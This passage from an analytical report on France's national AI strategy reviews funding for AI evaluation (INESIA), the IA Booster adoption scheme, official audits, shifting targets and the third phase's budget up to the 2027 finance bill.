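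The government announced €550 million for semiconductors in May 2026, a month after the Court's audit came out.

### Evaluation and safety

The second-phase budget includes €36 million for evaluating AI models and making them secure. Part of the plan was to create INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025. By 30 June 2025 the state had not committed any of the €36 million or chosen an operator to distribute it.

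INESIA brings together four existing organisations: Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The institute is not a separate legal body. The office responsible for national defence and security oversees it jointly with the Economy Ministry's enterprise directorate. This arrangement allowed INESIA to start without new legislation or a new administration, but while the €36 million remained uncommitted, it had to rely on its members' staff and budgets.

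The strategy had been quicker to fund product testing. It had paid €5.8 million towards four European facilities where developers can test AI products for health, agriculture, cities and manufacturing and check that they comply with regulations. Start-ups can use them for free. The facilities help companies that want to sell a product, but they are not designed to test whether the most capable general models are dangerous, which is the usual work of an AI safety institute.

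### IA Booster

IA Booster was the strategy's only scheme to help ordinary businesses adopt AI. Bpifrance runs it for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones. It had three levels by 2025:

1. Webinars and online courses introduced managers to AI. More than 20,000 people took part, and nearly 1,000 companies completed an online self-assessment.
2. A consultant spent two or three months studying a company's data and looking for ways to use AI. The company paid part of the cost. About 700 companies started one of these diagnostics.
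3. A consultant then helped the company to choose a product and plan how to introduce it. About 120 companies went this far.

Bpifrance had also planned to help companies test their chosen product, but there was no money for it. The government originally set aside €25 million for IA Booster but cut this to €10 million when it revised the AI budget in 2023. It preferred to invest in French AI start-ups, reasoning that a successful supplier could spread AI to many companies at once. This fit France 2030 as a whole, which generally supports companies that develop technology rather than those that buy it.

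According to the Court, every diagnostic found at least one simple and inexpensive use for AI. This is not very strong evidence, because the consultants' job was to find such uses. Only about one in six companies went on to the planning stage, which is more informative, although some of the others may have been able to continue without help. The Court also reports that the managers who took part would not otherwise have thought about AI so quickly or systematically.

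The coordinator's office, however, judged IA Booster's results mixed and said the scheme could not be expanded to reach large numbers of companies. It also questioned whether the scheme was correcting a real market failure, that is, whether businesses needed a subsidy to get this kind of advice. The government did not renew the funding.

The 2023 cut limited what the scheme could do, but the coordinator's office makes a reasonable point about scale. By mid-2025 the state had spent €7.5 million, or nearly €11,000 for each company that started a diagnostic, including webinars and later planning. At that rate, the original €25 million would have reached about 2,300 companies. Individual advice also takes time, since companies needed eight to ten months to get from a first idea to a project ready to begin.

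## What the assessments found and how the government responded

Five official assessments since 2023 cover all or part of this spending. The Cour des comptes wrote two, and the comité de surveillance des investissements d'avenir (CSIA), the independent committee that evaluates France 2030, wrote two more. The French government published the second CSIA assessment in April 2026. The fifth assessment is the Senate report by Michallet and Garnier.

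| Assessment | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court, April 2023 | Research and higher education in the first phase | Left out defence, business and public administration |
| Oversight committee, mid-2023 | Early stages of France 2030 | Did not look back at the first phase of the AI strategy |
| Court, November 2025 | The whole AI strategy | No comparison with what would have happened without the money |
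| Oversight committee, April 2026 | All of France 2030 | Outside study of AI still unfinished |
| Senate, April 2026 | AI in companies | About a dozen of over 200 pages on the French strategy |

For the 2025 report, the Court's auditors examined about twenty bodies and interviewed about fifty people, mostly between March and May. They sent their provisional findings to the organisations concerned and held hearings in September.

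The oversight committee has ten experts appointed by the Prime Minister and eight members of Parliament. For its 2026 report it heard about 600 people from some 410 organisations. It also uses studies by outside researchers and consultants, which are meant to estimate what would have happened without the plan. The SGPI both runs France 2030 and commissions these studies. The two most relevant here, a Collège de France study of AI in the economy and a Treasury study of the plan's macroeconomic effects, were still in progress in April 2026.

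### Successes and the evidence for them

The Court judges the strategy favourably on research, start-ups and generative AI. It places France among the leaders in Europe and says that the country can stand comparison with any competitor except the United States and China on most AI innovations. Its main evidence is as follows:

- France rose from fifth in the world in 2021 to third in 2023 for AI research, training and infrastructure, in a ranking by Stanford University.
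- It rose from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025.
- It has over 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world.
- It had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.
- It attracts more foreign investment projects in AI than any other European country.

The second phase probably explains little of this, because Stanford's third-place ranking is for 2023, before the state had committed most of that phase's research money. The first phase, which focused on research, is a more likely cause.

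France may also have risen in the Global AI Index earlier than the Court says. Tortoise Media, which compiles the index, seems to have ranked France fifth in its September 2024 edition. By either date, the state had paid out little of the second-phase money (€289 million by mid-2025), and the index also counts factors such as private investment and the business environment.

The start-up figures have a similar problem. In 2024 alone, these companies raised about seven times what the state had paid for the whole second phase. The number of start-ups also depends on which companies describe themselves as AI companies, and more of them had a reason to do so after ChatGPT was released. The amount raised is also uncertain. In the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the Prime Minister puts investment in French AI in 2024 at €2.7 billion, which may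 include more than start-ups' fundraising.

France's high rank can also hide a large gap with the United States. Valentin, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, writes that the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, while France produced three.

The Court has stronger evidence when it describes what the state bought directly, such as the extension of Jean Zay. It also says that the strategy "undeniably" helped to organise French AI research and to connect laboratories, companies and investors. Many of the people it consulted considered this network one of the strategy's main achievements. That is plausible, but it rests on the opinion of people who work in the field and often benefit from the funding. The Court says it is too early to judge the lasting effects of most second-phase research schemes.

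### What the strategy neglected

The second phase was meant to spread AI beyond specialists, but the Court finds that it largely failed to do so in companies, general education and public administration. About a third of the recommendations in Villani's 2018 report were still mostly unimplemented in 2025.

The strategy offered companies only IA Booster, and the Court concludes that the hoped-for acceleration in business adoption did not happen. Even so, according to Michallet and Garnier, AI use by small and medium-sized businesses nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The Court, citing a Microsoft study, notes that France is among the five countries where people use AI most, partly because it spreads informally.

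This could mean that businesses need no subsidy, and the Court accepts that paying companies to adopt AI carries a high risk of rewarding them for what they would have done anyway. But Michallet and Garnier warn that employees often bring in AI tools without security checks, and 32% of small businesses have no plans to use AI soon. The Court adds that fitting AI into a company's core work takes specialist advice that smaller firms may lack the time or money to get. The case for public help therefore seems weak for simple office tasks and stronger for production processes, where IA Booster's unfunded testing stage would have mattered most.

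General education received even less attention. The AI strategy's France 2030 funding did not extend to schools. Inria planned an online platform for continuing education in digital skills but found no funding for it. In July 2025 an official review of AI in university teaching estimated that its recommendations would cost €300–500 million over five years, and the government had not budgeted for this when the Court reported.

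The state also spent none of the strategy's money on AI in public administration from 2023 onwards. In June 2025, ministries were due to present plans for using AI, but they did not because the plans had too little substance. The government's digital directorate estimated that basic AI services for all public employees and wider use of the ministries' best existing tools would cost about €100 million a year from 2026, but there was no budget for this.

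These gaps all stem from how the government funded the strategy. France 2030 focuses on developing new technology and leaves little room for training teachers or modernising ministries, so anything outside its remit had no obvious source of money.

The government also started the third phase, like the second, without thoroughly evaluating the previous one. It made no detailed comparison with other countries' policies. The Direction générale des entreprises did carry out a small evaluation of the first phase's "AI Challenges", about a dozen projects that paired sponsoring companies and public bodies with AI developers. It found that the sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten.

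Of the seven recommendations in its April 2023 evaluation, the Court considers four implemented and two partly implemented. The government did nothing on the seventh, which was to estimate how many teachers and researchers with AI training France would need and to train them.

### Targets that changed along the way

When the government announced the second phase in November 2021, it set "indicators of success" for 2025. One target, as Valentin quotes it, was to capture 10–15% of the world market for embedded AI. In July 2026 he asked the government how close France had come to that target.

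Neither the Court nor the oversight committee gives a market share for embedded AI, and the government dropped market share when it chose new indicators for the strategy in 2024. The new indicator for both embedded and generative AI is the total raised by all French AI start-ups, with the target of being the highest in the EU. Money raised by a chatbot start-up therefore counts towards the result for embedded AI. Given how fragile the Court considers the embedded sector, France is very unlikely to have met the original target.

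The targets for business adoption have also changed. The 2024 indicators included a goal for 40% of companies with more than ten staff to use off-the-shelf AI by 2030. In July 2025 the government raised the target to 80% of small and medium-sized companies, half of the very smallest firms and every large group, also by 2030. It gave a starting point of 13% for small and medium-sized companies. Because the definitions differ, progress towards one set of targets is a poor guide to progress towards the other. If a company counts as using AI when its staff use a free chatbot, the new target may be fairly easy to reach.

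### The verdict on France 2030 as a whole

The oversight committee views the plan's pace more positively than the Court views that of the AI strategy. It calls the roll-out rapid, with about €10 billion committed each year since 2022, nearly four times the rate of the earlier investment programmes. By this measure AI was not behind the rest of the plan. 79% of its second-phase budget was committed by mid-2025, compared with the committee's figure of 75% for France 2030 as a whole. The two assessments differ mainly because the committee counts commitments, whereas the Court's criticism concerns payments and the time schemes took to begin.

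The committee also finds that companies and other partners contribute €1.30 for every euro of aid, and that the firms France 2030 supports account for 16.1% of French exports. Neither figure measures the plan's effect, because some partners would have invested without aid and the export figure mostly reflects the state's choice of companies that sell abroad. The committee goes further and credits public policy with France's rise of 11 places in ten years in the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation ranking, but this claim has the same weakness as the AI rankings.

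The two bodies largely agree on management. The committee says that decisions take too long for the pace of innovation and that the plan's complicated governance has diluted responsibility. It found that the government had only partly followed its 2023 advice. One of its 18 general recommendations is to give juries of leading international experts more say, so that the plan does not spread its money too thinly. This would change more for Bpifrance, which uses no outside experts, than for the ANR.

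### The Court's remedies

The Court made ten recommendations in November 2025. The most important was to replace the national AI coordinator with a general secretariat for AI, directly under the Prime Minister, by the end of the year. The secretariat would have its own interministerial team, control the AI budget across ministries and have authority over the bodies that carry out the policy. The Court argues that AI now affects most areas of government and can no longer be treated as one of many France 2030 strategies.

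The Court's plan for an AI secretariat with its own budget conflicts somewhat with the oversight committee's advice. The committee wants to strengthen the SGPI's control over issues that involve several ministries and return other tasks to individual ministries, but the secretariat would take part of that control away from the SGPI. The Court's plan suits AI better because AI policy also covers schools and public services, which lie outside France 2030, but it would add another central body to a system that both assessments describe as too complicated.

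The Court also wants the state to run more projects directly and rely less on many separate calls for projects. For companies trying out new uses of AI, it recommends cycles of three to six months, compared with about 18 months for a normal call. The ANR would gradually concentrate on open calls in which researchers propose the subjects. It has funded 720 AI projects that way since 2018, at a total cost of €340 million.

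The third main remedy is public procurement. The Court criticises the government's digital directorate for preferring to build its own tools, which may be worse than what French software companies already sell. It suggests that ministries could keep part of the savings they make with AI, which would give them a reason to buy it.

Michallet and Garnier also call for more public procurement, but they put more weight on training employees and on local chambers of commerce, which they consider best placed to help small firms if the chambers have enough money. Helping small firms is a large task, since France has 159,000 small and medium-sized companies, not counting 4.3 million very small ones, and IA Booster carried out about 700 diagnostics.

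### What the government has adopted

When the Court's deadline for the new secretariat passed, even the existing coordinator's post was vacant. The government filled it in March 2026, keeping the old arrangement at least for a time. Boero has since reported the creation of ARIANE, an authority dedicated to AI. Whether ARIANE amounts to what the Court proposed depends on whether it reports directly to the Prime Minister and controls the AI budget.

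The government has acted more visibly on AI in public services. In June 2026 Lecornu announced a "sovereign" AI assistant for about a million state employees, according to Xinhua. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would end its contract with the American data company Palantir and use a French supplier, ChapsVision. Both decisions are in line with the Court's advice, though Lecornu presented them as a way to avoid dependence on foreign technology. A month later, Valentin asked where the assistant would be hosted and whether the site had the state's highest cloud security certification, neither of which the government had made public.

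The government had already made business adoption a priority of the third phase several months before the Court published its report.

### The third phase

The government launched the third phase on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. In his foreword to the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Prime Minister wrote that the sudden arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reopened the race. The third phase's four priorities are computing power and other critical parts of the AI supply chain, training and recruitment, faster adoption, and trustworthy AI. Further announcements followed at trade and investment events in May and June, and the Court notes that each one adjusted the strategy.

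The plan for businesses, Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), came out on 1 July 2025. It includes:

- a network of 300 "AI ambassadors" to promote AI to companies;
- an online academy, as part of an effort to train 15 million working people by 2030;
- diagnostics run by Bpifrance, with the state paying 40% of the cost;
- state-guaranteed loans for smaller companies with major AI projects;
- Pionniers de l'IA, a €100 million scheme for ambitious projects in strategic industries.

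The money available is small compared with the target of training 15 million people. The plan relies partly on Compétences et métiers d'avenir, whose entire €200 million for AI would come to about €13 per person. That might pay for online tutorials but not for much teaching. The diagnostics continue IA Booster, although the coordinator's office had doubts about expanding it.

Pionniers de l'IA, run by Inria and Bpifrance, is more of a departure. It funds joint public-private projects on problems that existing AI products have not solved. It is meant to follow the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures and earned its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

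Much of the money in the third phase was not new. The Court lists these amounts:

| Measure | € million | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Pionniers de l'IA | 100 | No |
| Cloud services suited to AI | 100 | Yes, in the cloud strategy |
| Computing capacity | 70 | Yes, in the cloud strategy |
| AI chairs | 40 | Yes, in the second phase |
| New types of chips and related software | 25 | No |
| Total | 335 | |

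The Court mentions an earlier budget for all but €125 million (37%) of the money. The state had committed an average of about €280 million a year to AI in 2023–2025, and the Court found the amounts announced for the third phase far below those for the first two. It warned that the government might put off the large investments that wider adoption requires.

### The €655 million and the 2027 budget

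Lecornu announced €655 million on 16 June 2026. If all of it came on top of the €335 million in earlier measures, the third phase would reach about €990 million, close to the €1,055 million programmed for the second. Lecornu said the money would support infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry, but Xinhua reports no breakdown or timetable, so it is unclear whether the €655 million includes any of the earlier €335 million.

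France 2030's overall budget has not grown, so the government most likely assigned some of the plan's uncommitted money to AI. In that case, the €655 million adds to AI funding without increasing state spending.

This could also explain why the promised money is hard to find in the 2027 budget bill, which the government presented on 1 October. Boero notes that the bill has no article on AI. Money from the plan's existing budget would not necessarily need its own article, so the absence of one does not prove that the government has dropped the promise, but it does make the promise difficult for Parliament to check.

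Public finances are a bigger risk. In July the government planned for state spending, excluding defence and interest payments, to grow a quarter as fast as prices in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Bercy publie un projet de dépenses ultramaîtrisées pour 2027* (2026). The Sénat's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2027* forecasts a public deficit of 5.0% of GDP, up from the 2.7% forecast for that year in France's 2023 budget plan. Similar pressure in 2023 contributed to the cuts in the second phase. The 2027 budget bill is now before the Senate, and its amounts can still change before Parliament adopts it.
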